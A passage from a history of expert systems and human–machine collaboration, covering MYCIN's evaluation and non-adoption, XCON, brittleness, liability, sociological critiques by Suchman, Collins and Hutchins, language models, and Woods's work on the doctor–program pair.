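| Five specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

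MYCIN had the highest rating of the ten, but its 52 acceptable ratings were far too close to the best specialist's 50 to show that it was better. It is reasonable to conclude that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the specialists for cases like these, and better than the student. The original doctors missed nothing either, but partly because they prescribed more drugs. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

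The judges also disagreed with one another. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four added a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice as unacceptable. So a score of 65% doesn't mean MYCIN was wrong 35% of the time. Yu and colleagues considered the small number of cases the main weakness of their study, and said the program still needed testing in a clinic.

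The test compared MYCIN with doctors and did not study doctors using MYCIN, so it provides no evidence of augmentation or synergy. People had also done much of the work before the program started, by examining the patients, ordering the tests and summarising the results.

### Why hospitals never used it

The team had already stopped developing MYCIN by the time these results appeared. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, its builders explained why it was not used in hospitals. Their explanation was much more ordinary than the common story that fear of lawsuits kept it out because nobody knew who would be liable for a computer's mistake.

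Most doctors were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics and saw no need for help, despite evidence that they often chose badly. A doctor who wanted MYCIN's advice had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take half an hour or even an hour. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. The team considered connecting MYCIN to those computers but lacked the resources. Two of the physicians who had supplied its knowledge were leaving Stanford, money for more medical rules was hard to find, and the computer scientists wanted to work on a better design. Within five years, new antibiotics had made much of the program's advice out of date.

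MYCIN's builders thought liability mattered, though it isn't on this list. They noted elsewhere in the book that a doctor who follows advice without understanding the alternatives might be negligent. But MYCIN never reached a trial on the wards, so no hospital had the chance to reject it on legal grounds.

The group's next program, ONCOCIN, helped doctors give chemotherapy according to experimental treatment plans. This time the designers began by studying how the clinic worked. Doctors already filled in a form for each patient, so the designers put the form on a screen. The doctor could enter the data in any order and leave most of it blank, and the program then proposed a treatment that she could accept or change. This took her five to seven minutes and replaced paperwork she would have had to do anyway. The Stanford oncology clinic began using ONCOCIN on a limited scale in May 1981, and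 the team later tried a version that commented on the doctor's own plan.

Schlumberger's developers also found that the reasoning was a small part of the job. Smith, who worked on the Dipmeter Advisor, reports that the user interface made up 42% of its code, while the rules and the program that applied them made up 30%. Some clients valued the graphics more than the AI.

### What doctors said they wanted

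Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for accepting a computer's advice, on a scale from −2 to 2. The ability to explain its advice rated highest, at 1.42. The physicians did not insist on perfection, rating "should never make an incorrect diagnosis" at −0.45. They were also readier to accept programs that helped with their work than programs that took over tasks they traditionally did themselves.

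On average, the physicians thought it slightly unlikely that such programs would cause serious legal and ethical problems, which is more evidence against the story about lawsuits. But they expected patients to blame the program when treatment went wrong.

The sample probably overrepresents enthusiasts. Of the 146 respondents, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 came from a group of Stanford faculty and local doctors, of whom 41% replied. The survey also asked what doctors wanted from such programs in general, and they may not use a program even if it has everything they asked for. Most importantly, the survey didn't test whether explanations help doctors recognise bad advice. A convincing explanation might just make them more likely to accept whatever the program recommends.

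### XCON, the expert system that people used

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer manufacturer, used an expert system every day from 1980. Customers could order its VAX computers with many different processors, disks, cabinets and cables, and the orders often had missing or incompatible parts. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the program, which DEC named XCON. It added missing parts to each order and worked out where everything should go. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders. By DEC's own estimates, it was 95 to 98% accurate and saved the company about $25 million a year.

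XCON was much easier to adopt than MYCIN. DEC already had the orders, so nobody had to answer sixty questions at a terminal. If XCON left out a cable, a technician would probably notice while assembling the machine, and DEC could send another one. DEC also paid for the program, benefited from it and bore the cost of most of its mistakes. XCON came close to fully automating one task, but in a setting where people could find and fix the errors cheaply. Its success is therefore not evidence that the same arrangement would be safe for prescribing drugs.

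XCON was expensive to maintain because DEC kept changing its products. The program started with about 750 rules. By 1987 it had around 6,200, and Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that about half of them changed every year.

Smith calls getting knowledge out of experts by hand the biggest obstacle in the history of applied AI, and adds that the upkeep never ends. INTERNIST, a program for diagnosing internal diseases, contained about 500,000 pieces of medical knowledge and could diagnose 1,000 diseases. Attempts to sell it failed, so there was no money to keep it up to date, and it fell out of use. By contrast, a program for diagnosing faults in power-station turbines, supported by a large business, had been in use for 30 years by 2015. An expert system that was excellent when its builders tested it could be out of date a few years later, and the old test would then no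 longer justify users' trust in it.

### Brittleness and the human window

John McCarthy, another signatory of the Dartmouth proposal, once told MYCIN that a male patient's sample had come from his amniotic fluid, the fluid around a baby in the womb. The program accepted this and continued. The team had added a rule that male patients are not pregnant, to keep the program from looking stupid, but evidently nothing in the program connected amniotic fluid with pregnancy.

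MYCIN's builders replied that McCarthy had done this "maliciously", and that they had designed the program for cooperative users who understood medicine. The reply is partly fair, since no doctor would enter such a thing on purpose. But doctors make typing errors, and a human specialist would have questioned this one at once. McCarthy also gave an example that involves no user error. He wrote that MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else for a patient with cholera. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died long before then.

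Researchers call this weakness brittleness. A brittle program performs like an expert on the problems its designers had in mind and fails badly, without warning, on problems just outside them. This makes calibrated trust difficult, because people usually decide how much to rely on an adviser by how good the earlier advice was. Users couldn't infer from MYCIN's good advice on meningitis that it would give sensible advice on cholera, as they probably could with a human specialist. Knowledge engineers could add a rule for each failure they found, but critics such as Harry Collins and Lucy Suchman doubted that rules could ever capture everything competent people know.

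Donald Michie, who led early AI research at Edinburgh, worried that programs could become too good for people to follow. He argued that people can follow and check a program's reasoning only if it demands neither too much memory nor too much calculation, and he called this range the "human window". A chess endgame illustrates the problem. In the 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had a computer work out the best move in every position with a king and queen against a king and rook. The side with the queen should normally win. Walter Browne, a US champion, took the queen against Thompson's program and failed to win within the fifty moves the rules allowed. After studying the endgame he tried again and won on the fiftieth move. The program defended perfectly, but many of its moves looked like blunders to strong players.

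If Thompson's table had contained an error, the resulting move might have looked just as strange. Outside the human window, nobody watching can tell whether a program is being clever or has broken down. In chess the result is a lost game, but Michie was also thinking of nuclear power stations and air traffic control, where an operator may have only minutes to decide whether to intervene. He wanted designers to keep such programs inside the window even if they performed less well. If a program that nobody understands makes fewer mistakes than one that people can follow, someone may die because of that choice. The choice makes most sense where a person has time to check the program's reasoning and can do something about an error.

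MYCIN's rules were written in English, but this made the program only partly understandable to doctors. A doctor could read any one rule without seeing why the program considered it at that point or how it interacted with hundreds of others. The team declined to publish the rules as a guide for physicians, explaining that the rules were not readable as text and made more sense in use.

### Who was liable for bad advice?

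In the early 1980s, American lawyers began to ask who should pay when an expert system's advice injured someone. Vincent Brannigan and Ruth Dayhoff examined the question for medical programs in 1981. There was little case law on such programs, so lawyers had to argue from older cases on other subjects.

Liability for a program's advice depended largely on whether the advice counted as a product or a service. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took every reasonable care. Someone who gives professional advice is usually liable only for negligence. In 1981 a US appeals court treated a printed chart for landing aircraft as a product. This helped lawyers argue that a program should count as one too, since it also supplies information. But MYCIN's designers had modelled it on a consultation with a specialist, which is a service.

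The doctor was an obvious person to sue, because she made the final decision. If she had followed bad advice, she could hardly defend herself by saying that the computer had told her to. But she might also be liable for failing to consult a good program. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but the court decided that following common practice was no excuse. By the same reasoning, once a program prescribed as well as specialists, a court might decide that a careful doctor ought to use it. Of the 15 requirements in Teach and Shortliffe's survey, physicians gave the lowest rating, −0.80, to the suggestion that such a system should become the standard for acceptable medical practice.

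A lawyer could also pursue the hospital, the company that sold the program, the engineer who had written the rules or the expert who had supplied them. MYCIN's record of who wrote its rules would have helped. Rule 578, for example, carried the name of Victor Yu, who also ran the blinded test. But a sound rule can still do harm when the program combines it with others or applies it to a patient its author never had in mind. In the amniotic fluid case, the error came from a missing rule, so there was no author to hold accountable.

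## 1976 to today: The argument that intelligence is social

When someone found a gap in MYCIN, such as its failure to question amniotic fluid in a male patient, its builders could add a rule. From the mid-1970s, some critics argued that no number of rules would be enough, because competent people rely on what they have picked up by living and working with others.

People who say that intelligence is "social" may mean different things. They may mean that money, fashion and professional habits influence what AI researchers build. They may mean that competence rests on shared practices that nobody can write down in full. Or they may mean that a group of people and their tools often does the thinking, rather than any one member alone. Someone can accept any of these claims and reject the others, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

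### Social forces on AI research

The claim about research is the easiest to support. *Man and Machine* (Ahuja, 2013) describes the effect of reputation, besides the military funding that pushed the field towards narrow programs. When Nils Nilsson interviewed for a job at the Stanford Research Institute in 1961, a researcher warned him that neural networks were "premature" and that working on them could harm his reputation. The advice was sensible for his career but poor in the long run, since today's language models are neural networks.

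In a 1989 article, Ronald Schwartz treated AI as a sociological phenomenon. Ahuja draws on the article to describe the field as a set of competing groups with different aims. By the end of the 1990s, most of these groups had accepted a common definition of an intelligent agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts to maximise its chances of success. Ahuja suggests that they accepted it partly because it let each group work on its own problem, with its own methods, and sell the result.

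From 1986, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent several years in laboratories that built expert systems. The knowledge engineers there thought of knowledge as something they could extract from an expert's head, so they interviewed experts and seldom watched them work. She later studied a program that explained migraine to patients, and found that it mostly contained what doctors thought patients should know, which was not always what patients wanted to ask about.

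Ahuja goes on to argue that social forces steered researchers away from common sense, that their programs therefore cope badly with social situations, and that AI needs a sociological view of intelligence. The last claim doesn't follow from the others. Governments decide which physics research to pay for, but that doesn't mean physics needs a sociological view of electrons. The same social forces might have kept researchers from developing a good theory of common sense that had nothing sociological in it. Forsythe's work comes closer to supporting Ahuja's conclusion, because she could point to things missing from a program and trace them to its builders' idea of knowledge. But even she showed only that the engineers had left things out, and whether they could ever have put everything in is a separate question about competence.

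Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that intelligence means nothing apart from a particular social and cultural setting, and that a computer does not grow up in one as a person does. Ten years earlier he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements back into questions. It did not understand what people told it, but they confided in it so readily that he was alarmed. He also argued that people should not hand some decisions, such as a judge's, to computers even if computers could make them. This moral argument could be right even if he was wrong about what machines can learn.

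### Suchman's photocopier

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied what happened when people tried to follow a machine's instructions. Customers had complained that a large photocopier was "too complicated", which puzzled its designers. Suchman watched new users in offices for about twenty hours and found that they were confused, as she was herself. She decided she needed videotape to work out why.

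The machine in her main study was the same copier with an "expert help system" attached. As Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, explains, it worked like this:

1. The user answered questions on a screen about her originals and the copies she wanted.
2. The program matched her answers to a type of job, and the job to a stored plan.
3. It displayed the instructions for the plan a few at a time. The last instruction in each display was for an action the machine could detect, such as closing a cover.
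4. When the machine detected that action, it moved on to the next display.

The program was flexible enough to skip instructions that a user repeating a job had already carried out. To choose a display, it started from the last step of the plan and checked backwards until it found a step whose conditions the user had not yet met, much as MYCIN worked back from its goal.

The copier could detect papers in its trays, covers opening and closing, and choices on the screen. It could not detect the user reading an instruction aloud, asking what it meant, or looking for the part it referred to. Suchman filmed people using the system for the first time. Some worked in pairs, which was useful because people doing a job together have to tell each other what they think is going on. She set out each session in four columns: the users' actions that the machine could not detect, the actions it could detect,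 the machine's response, and the designers' reasons for that response.

Most of what made the users' behaviour understandable was in the first column. Suchman could tell what they were trying to do because she could see and hear them, while the machine registered their behaviour only "through a key-hole". Users also took each new display to mean that they had done everything right so far, although the machine had checked only the last action. For example, a display might tell a user to lay a page face down and close the cover. If she lays it face up, the machine detects the closed cover and moves on, so she reasonably assumes the page is fine. Suchman called one form of this trouble a "garden path", in which nobody notices the misunderstanding when it happens, and by the time someone does, its source may be impossible to find.

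People who teach face to face deal with this by watching the learner. Suchman cites a 1982 study by Burke of instructors explaining how to put together a toy water pump. Whether they spoke or wrote mattered less than whether they could interact with the learner. Face to face, they began with a very short description and added to it if the learner seemed lost. Instructors who could not interact tended to over-explain, presumably because they, like the copier's designers, had to guess in advance what would go wrong.

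Suchman contrasted a European navigator, who charts a course and works to stay on it, with a navigator from Truk in the Pacific, who sets off towards an island and adjusts to the wind, waves and stars as he goes. She concluded that everyone acts like the Trukese navigator, even people who have a plan. A plan or set of instructions describes how things should turn out, but the person still has to find a way of getting there with whatever the situation provides.

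The study was limited to one machine, had no comparison group, and used tasks that Suchman knew gave new users trouble. She wanted to describe how misunderstandings arise, not to measure how often they do. The results could also be explained by the copier having too few sensors. A camera could have detected the page lying face up, but it would not have been enough for the machine to work out why two people were pointing at the wrong tray and arguing. Suchman could work that out, and on the sociological view she could do so because she belonged to the same society as the users.

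### Collins and the user's repairs

In the early 1970s Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, studied British scientists who were trying to build a TEA laser, then a new kind of gas laser. None of them managed it from published papers alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and those people often couldn't say which part of their knowledge had made the difference.

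In the 1980s Collins helped build an expert system that gave advice on growing crystals, and he came to see such programs as a way of testing theories of knowledge. Collins (1990), in *Artificial Experts*, argued that computers are limited because nobody can put into symbols what every member of a community knows, but that they gain abilities from the way people fit them into society. He thus located expertise in the community, while the knowledge engineers treated it as a property of special individuals. Collins (2011), in *Three Dimensions of Expertise*, notes that psychologists and philosophers also tend to treat it that way.

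He argues that expert systems seem to work because users repair their gaps without noticing. For example, a woman who is 5 feet 9 inches tall and needs her height in centimetres multiplies 69 by 2.54 on a pocket calculator and gets 175.26. Nobody knows her height to a tenth of a millimetre, so she writes 175 on the form. She has decided what the number is for and how exact it should be, but she will say that the calculator converted her height. MYCIN's users contributed much more. A doctor had to decide which findings were worth entering, understand the questions as the programmers meant them, and disregard advice that made no sense. The builders conceded much of this when they told McCarthy that they had counted on cooperative users.

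If Collins is right, a program of this kind should do best with users who already share most of the relevant knowledge, and worst with outsiders, who may need it more. Its performance should also drop when designers remove the user, so a good record as an adviser would not show that it was ready to work alone. Collins did think that machines could fully replace people in tasks that people try to do in exactly the same way each time, such as dialling a telephone number.

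XCON fits Collins's theory fairly well, since it worked almost without help but technicians were there to catch its mistakes. However, the theory can explain nearly any result after the fact, because Collins can credit a machine's success to its users and blame its failure on its lack of a society. Researchers could test the theory by changing the users and keeping the program the same. If novices and specialists got equally good results from the same expert system, or if it did just as well with nobody there, then the users' repairs would not explain its success as he claims.

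### Vera and Simon's reply

"Situated action", Suchman's term for what people do in particular circumstances, became the name of a movement. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, took the movement's central claim to be that symbols cannot explain how people deal with the real world, and argued that the claim was false. Herbert Simon had a lot at stake in the dispute because he had helped to write the General Problem Solver.

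Vera and Simon used "symbol" to mean a pattern that a system can store, compare with other patterns and use to refer to something, such as a cat or an arm movement. People may use such symbols without being aware of it. For example, an experienced driver doesn't think about the steering wheel when going round a bend. They modelled her with a single rule: if the road curves left, turn left. The rule can be this simple because a lot of processing has already turned the light reaching her eyes into the symbol for a bend. She becomes aware of more detail when something goes wrong with the car.

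Vera and Simon also defended plans. Suchman had written that people work out a route before they canoe down rapids, but once in the water they "effectively abandon the plan" and rely on skill. Vera and Simon replied that anyone likely to abandon the plan would be foolish to set off. They said a good plan is a strategy for choosing each action using current information, and a canoeist's plan includes ways of recovering when she drifts off course. They also doubted that any complicated tool could be easy to use at first, since people have to learn even how to deal with one another. Their doubt is a fair reason not to apply the copier study to experienced users, though Suchman had filmed beginners because the designers meant the system to explain itself.

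Vera and Simon are more convincing than Suchman about plans. Her description of the canoeist seems unrealistic, and most people would call a strategy with fallbacks a plan. But their reply does not refute her best evidence, the copier. A strategy with fallbacks works only if the system can detect which situation it is in. The copier's program already adjusted to what the user had done, and it still went wrong whenever it could not detect the fact that mattered.

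Their victory on symbols is less impressive, because they define the word so broadly that almost any system that perceives, remembers and acts will turn out to use symbols. It is hard to think of an observation that would have proved them wrong. They could point to working programs, including one that drove a vehicle, but a program that drives with symbols doesn't show that people drive that way. Suchman replied in the same journal, as did William Clancey, who had earlier criticised MYCIN's rules for leaving out the reasons behind them. In *Situated action*, Clancey (1993) objected that a program's representations are descriptions written and interpreted by people, and that processes in the brain need not resemble them. *Situated cognition*, a later review of the dispute, concludes that Vera and Simon rebutted many of the claims against them but overlooked an important reading of the situated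 view.

The exchange hardly touched the idea that competence depends on shared practice, because the driver in Vera and Simon's example is alone on the road. Flashing your headlights means "go ahead" in some places and "get out of my way" in others. Vera and Simon held that symbols can represent social conventions like these, and a programmer could no doubt write a rule for each country. But the conventions keep changing, and the only way to find out the current ones is to ask or watch the people who follow them. DEC had much the same difficulty with XCON, even though its engineers only had to keep up with their own company's products.

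### Groups that think with their tools

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied navigation on a US Navy ship for *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Close to land, sailors on each side of the ship took bearings on landmarks. Another sailor wrote the bearings down, and a different one drew them as lines on a chart. The lines crossed at the ship's position. The team and its instruments had calculated that position, although no individual had.

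Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) turned this into advice for designers in *Distributed Cognition*. They argued that a process can count as thinking even if it runs through several people, their equipment and the results of earlier work. One of their cases is the airspeed indicator in an airliner. Designers had replaced the traditional round dial with a moving strip of numbers called a tape. Hutchins observed pilots in flight, interviewed them and took part in their training. He found that they rarely thought of speed as a number. Instead, they compared the needle's position on the dial with the speeds that mattered for that flight. The tape showed the speed correctly but lacked the layout that pilots used to judge it. The Boeing 737-700, the newest airliner at the time, displayed a copy of the old dial on its screen.

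A designer who tested only whether pilots could read the tape would have missed this. Whether pilots fly less safely with a tape is a separate question that requires a cockpit trial.

Hutchins's claim doesn't depend on Collins's. Plotting a ship's position is among the most rule-bound kinds of work, and Simon could have accepted that the whole team does the thinking and then written a program to model the team. Where one draws the boundary of the thinking system is also partly a matter of convenience. A designer who says that only the people think, and that the chart helps them, will build the same instruments, provided she studies how they use the chart.

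Meanwhile, some computer scientists were building programs from many parts that ran at the same time, an approach called distributed AI. Carl Hewitt compared large computer systems to offices, where people have conflicting information, nobody is in charge of everything, and the staff settle matters by negotiating. Les Gasser argued that researchers should begin with many participants and treat knowledge as something those participants produce together. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star proposed replacing the Turing test, which a machine passes if a questioner can't tell it from a person, with a "Durkheim test", named after the French sociologist Émile Durkheim. A community would adopt, use and modify a system, which would count as intelligent to the extent that it was useful in the community's work.

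MYCIN failed by Star's standard, since no hospital ever used it, while XCON passed. That seems right as a judgment of their usefulness but much less convincing as a judgment of their advice, because MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists did. A community can also be happy with a system that is wrong, especially if the people the system harms have no say. To judge whether a program is any good, a hospital needs both Star's test and the blinded comparison.

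In *Hybrid collective intelligence in a human–AI society*, Peeters, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020) describe a modern version of this position, which holds that true intelligence lies only in groups of people and machines that work together over time. They point out that AI researchers tend to recognise an achievement only if nobody helped the program while it was running, whereas people who study collective intelligence do not consider such help cheating. For Collins, an observer has to subtract that help before deciding what the machine can do. Both approaches are reasonable because they measure different things. A hospital choosing how to organise its wards should measure the doctor and the program together, but if it plans to remove the doctor, it needs to know what the program can do without that help.

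### Do language models meet Collins's condition?

Developers train a language model to predict text, using an enormous amount of writing that contains much of what communities take for granted. They don't write out rules for what the model should know about the world. A current model will normally flag a mention of amniotic fluid in a male patient without a programmer having had to anticipate the case.

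In 1997 Collins proposed an "editing test" for what he called the deep problem of AI. The machine would have to correct badly written passages it had never seen before, as well as a literate speaker could. This is difficult because the editor has to work out what the writer meant, including when a mistake is deliberate. Collins thought a program would need to share in the culture of the people who used the language. Language models now do this sort of editing routinely, which is a serious difficulty for the critics' early predictions. Either the models have acquired enough of the culture from its writing, or the test requires less of it than he supposed.

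Another of Collins's experiments supports the case for the models. He had spent decades talking to physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing any of their physics. In 2006 he and one of the physicists each wrote answers to the same seven technical questions, and nine specialists compared them. Seven couldn't tell which set came from the physicist, and two chose Collins. He has argued from such results that a person can learn to talk like an expert just by immersion in experts' conversation. If a sociologist can learn that much through language without any laboratory work, it is harder to insist that a program needs a body or a job to do the same. Collins can reply that he learned from live conversation, in which physicists corrected him, and that the laser builders of the 1970s could not build a working laser from the written papers alone.

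In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs Sociology of Knowledge*, published in *AI & Society*, Collins allows that the new systems handle language startlingly well and could keep up with changing knowledge by learning from the internet, but he denies that this is the same as being brought up in a society. Children acquire a moral sense, including a regard for the truth, before they learn most of their facts. Developers train a model on text first and only afterwards use people's corrections to adjust its behaviour. He thinks this helps explain why models have produced fabrications as fluently as facts. He also accepts that machines might one day acquire the equivalent of an upbringing, so the limit comes from how developers train them now. He wants people to pay attention to who makes the corrections.

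Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans argued instead, in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (*Science*, 2025), that it is a mistake to think of these models mainly as intelligent agents. They compared the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what many others have learned. On this account, asking whether a language model belongs to society is like asking whether a library does. The comparison explains where a model's knowledge comes from, and why the people who wrote its training text might have a claim on the money it makes. It works less well once a company gives a model tools and lets it send messages or spend money, because a library doesn't take actions.

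Language models meet the common-knowledge part of Collins's condition, at least well enough to defeat the old argument that programmers would have to write all that knowledge down. They mostly get by without meeting the part about membership. When a junior radiologist describes a scan in an odd way, her colleagues tell her. She may change her habits or persuade them to change theirs, and if she is careless she may lose her job. A model's developers can retrain it on her colleagues' complaints, and its next reports may be better than hers. But it has no standing among them to lose, which matters most when colleagues need to rely on one another over months or years.

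### Cooperation with partners known to be machines

Experiments on cooperation give some idea of how people treat a partner without that standing. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) review evidence that people often cooperate less with a partner when they know it is a machine, a recurrent finding called the "machine penalty". Other studies in their review found that people were more willing to exploit machines and felt less guilty about it.

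In a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either a human or a bot. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The experimenters told some players the truth about their partner and misled others, so that they could separate the effect of how the partner played from the effect of what players believed their partner was. The bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when players knew they were facing a bot.

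The players were evidently responding to more than their partner's moves. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that people can expect a machine to cooperate without feeling that they owe it anything in return. That fits the sociological view that cooperation depends partly on obligations between members of a group. The bot played the game better than people did, so the players' response doesn't show that it lacked competence. The penalty also isn't fixed, since rewards and punishments reduced people's bias against partners they assumed to be machines in an experiment by Makovi and colleagues.

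A company that wanted more cooperation could hide the fact that its agent is a machine, but this would deceive people, and they might well stop cooperating when they found out. Changing the incentives is slower, but it doesn't require deception.

Machines can also change how people treat each other. Shirado and colleagues had pairs of people remotely drive robotic vehicles in a task that required them to give way to one another. When the vehicles had automatic steering assistance, drivers made fewer concessions in return for their partner's, and the effect lasted after the experimenters switched the assistance off. To detect this, they had to test the vehicles together and keep testing after the assistance ended.

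### Testing and answering for the whole arrangement

If users make up for a program's gaps, its reliability depends on who uses it and how, so developers should test it where people will use it, with the same staff, equipment and time pressure. A laboratory test is still worth doing first, because it is cheaper and can rule out a bad program before anyone gets hurt. But a test result describes how the program performed under particular conditions. If a hospital changes the screen, replaces specialists with trainees or halves the time for each case, the old figures may no longer be a good guide to how far to trust the program.

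Yasseri and colleagues give an example of two offices that use the same AI system to recommend how to divide up work. In one, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the recommendations are the default and employees have to justify any change. The system has much more influence in the second office, although it is no better. Employees there may even follow it more while trusting it less.

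The same reasoning is risky when applied to blame. If competence belongs to the whole arrangement, perhaps its failures do too, and then everyone involved can point to someone else. The developer says the hospital misused the program, the hospital says the doctor should have checked, and the doctor says nobody gave her time. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Peeters and colleagues describe a related danger, that problems arising at the level of the whole system are hard for anyone to oversee. Yasseri and colleagues insist that responsibility stays with the people and organisations that set up, run and oversee a system, and say that designers, organisations, regulators and users share responsibility for reducing bias. Sharing responsibility among so many could easily leave an injured person with nobody to complain to.

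The objection is a good one, but only against inferring who must answer for an error from how it happened. Navies don't make that inference. Several sailors may use a chart to fix a ship's position together, and an inquiry into a grounding will examine what each of them did, but the captain is accountable for the ship, and everyone knew that before it left harbour. A hospital can likewise name the person accountable for a program before anyone uses it. Because naming someone without authority only decides in advance whom to blame, the hospital would also have to give her a captain's powers, including the power to stop using the program.

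## 1983–1999: From systems that give answers to systems that comment on a person's answer

By the early 1980s, most expert systems for professionals followed MYCIN's pattern of asking the user questions and then giving a conclusion. Some designers came to think the pattern itself led people to reject good advice and accept bad advice. From 1983 they began to design systems in which the person proposed an answer and the program commented on it.

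### Responsibility without authority

David Woods, a psychologist at the Westinghouse research centre in Pittsburgh, made the best-known case against the computer consultant. In *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods (1985) described an imaginary consultant program whose solutions the user could only accept or override, and left readers to judge how closely real programs resembled it.

Woods thought the designers of such a program had worked on making its answers correct and left the user to do whatever they hadn't automated. The user gathers the data and filters out bad solutions, while the machine controls the exchange. If users don't accept its solutions, the designers treat this as a separate problem with the users. In 1983, for example, two researchers suggested that doctors should be able to enter the facts they considered important, even if the program didn't use them. Woods thought users'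 reluctance was more often a sign of bad design.

Filtering is hard because the program has done the reasoning, and its explanation is an argument for its own solution. Woods wrote that researchers knew very little about how well people could spot a wrong solution or how much expertise this took. The programs' confidence figures, like MYCIN's certainty factors, could also mislead users. In many programs, the figures could only rank the options, so a diagnosis rated 0.8 was not necessarily twice as likely as one rated 0.4.

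The user is also responsible for the outcome. In principle she has the authority to override the program, but Woods doubted that she has it in practice. If she overrides it and the patient dies, she will have to explain why she ignored an expert system. Woods called this a "responsibility/authority double-bind" and expected some people to escape it by always rejecting the program's output, perhaps by finding reasons to call it unreliable. Others would always accept it, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. A doctor who refers a patient to a human specialist usually hands over both the authority and the responsibility, but a doctor who uses the program keeps the responsibility and loses much of the authority.

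Woods had reports of the double-bind from older decision aids and an automated steel mill, but none from an expert system. His argument was a prediction about programs that few people yet used at work.

### Measuring the pair

Woods and the psychologist Erik Hollnagel had proposed an alternative in 1983, the joint cognitive system, which Xu still recommends. It treats the person and the machine as one unit, which changes what counts as a good result. Woods cited the blinded test of MYCIN as an example of judging a program by whether its own answers were usually correct. He wanted to know how well the doctor did with the program, and his standard was that the pair should do better than either could alone.

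A pair can easily fall short of that standard. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a program gets 90 of 100 cases right. The user spots half of its ten errors and corrects them, which gains five cases. She also overrules nine of its 90 correct answers and puts wrong ones in their place. The pair gets 86 cases right, so the program would have done better without her. If p is the program's accuracy, d the share of its errors that she corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that she spoils, then:

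accuracy of the pair = p + (1 − p)d − pf

The user and the program together are more accurate than the program alone only if d/f is greater than p/(1 − p), where p is the program's accuracy, d is the share of its errors that the user corrects, and f is the share of its correct answers that she changes to wrong ones. If the program is 90% accurate, d must be more than nine times f, and if it is 99% accurate, more than 99 times. A user whose changes improve a mediocre program's results can therefore make a good program's results worse.

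Woods reached a similar view from mathematical models of a person checking an automatic alarm. The person and alarm together could do much better or much worse than the alarm alone, depending on how readily the alarm went off, how busy the person was and how she monitored it. He concluded that people should weigh a machine's output with their own evidence rather than simply accept or reject it.

The same arithmetic can support full automation, since removing a user who filters badly raises the score. Woods accepted an automated decision system where the problem was a dangerous environment. Otherwise, he wanted designers to find out what people were getting wrong before building anything. For example, operators in an emergency often settle on one explanation too early and stick to it. A program that offers its own explanation might make them consider fewer alternatives, even if its explanations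 are usually right.

Woods also looked at how people advise each other, citing Alty and Coombs's study of university computer users who went to an adviser for help. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser behaved much like an expert system, asking for particular facts and then announcing a solution, often to a narrower problem than the one the user had. In the better meetings, the adviser and the user shared control and worked out together what the problem was.

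### Technicians who took charge

*Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987) studied technicians who used a real expert system to find faults in an electromechanical device. The system's designers had given the technicians the role that Woods objected to, in which the program chose the tests and the technician carried them out and typed in the results.

The sessions often departed from the path the designers had expected. Technicians misunderstood questions or entered wrong results, and some faults were beyond the program's knowledge. The program would then keep requesting tests that had little to do with the fault. Technicians who simply followed its instructions tended to get stuck. The more successful ones formed their own idea of what was wrong, worked out what the program's tests were meant to establish, and redirected it when it went off course. This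 required them to understand the device, although the designers had treated them mainly as a source of data.

Roth and colleagues did not assign some technicians to take charge and others to obey, so the active ones may have done better because they were more skilled at finding faults rather than because they took charge. But the study shows that the program depended on its users for more than its designers had planned, as Collins would have expected.

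### The "Greek Oracle"

Randolph Miller joined the INTERNIST project as a medical student in 1973 and later turned against the way its program, INTERNIST-1, worked. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, compared it to consulting an oracle, because a doctor who could not make a diagnosis gave the computer the whole case and waited for its answer. They thought this ambitious model was partly why doctors had not taken up diagnostic programs.

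Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Projects*, reports that a consultation with INTERNIST-1 usually took 60 to 90 minutes. The doctor typed in the case using the program's vocabulary of about 5,000 findings, then watched while the program slowly worked towards a diagnosis. The team came to realise that few doctors lost all their diagnostic ability when they met a difficult case, and that most needed help with only part of the problem.

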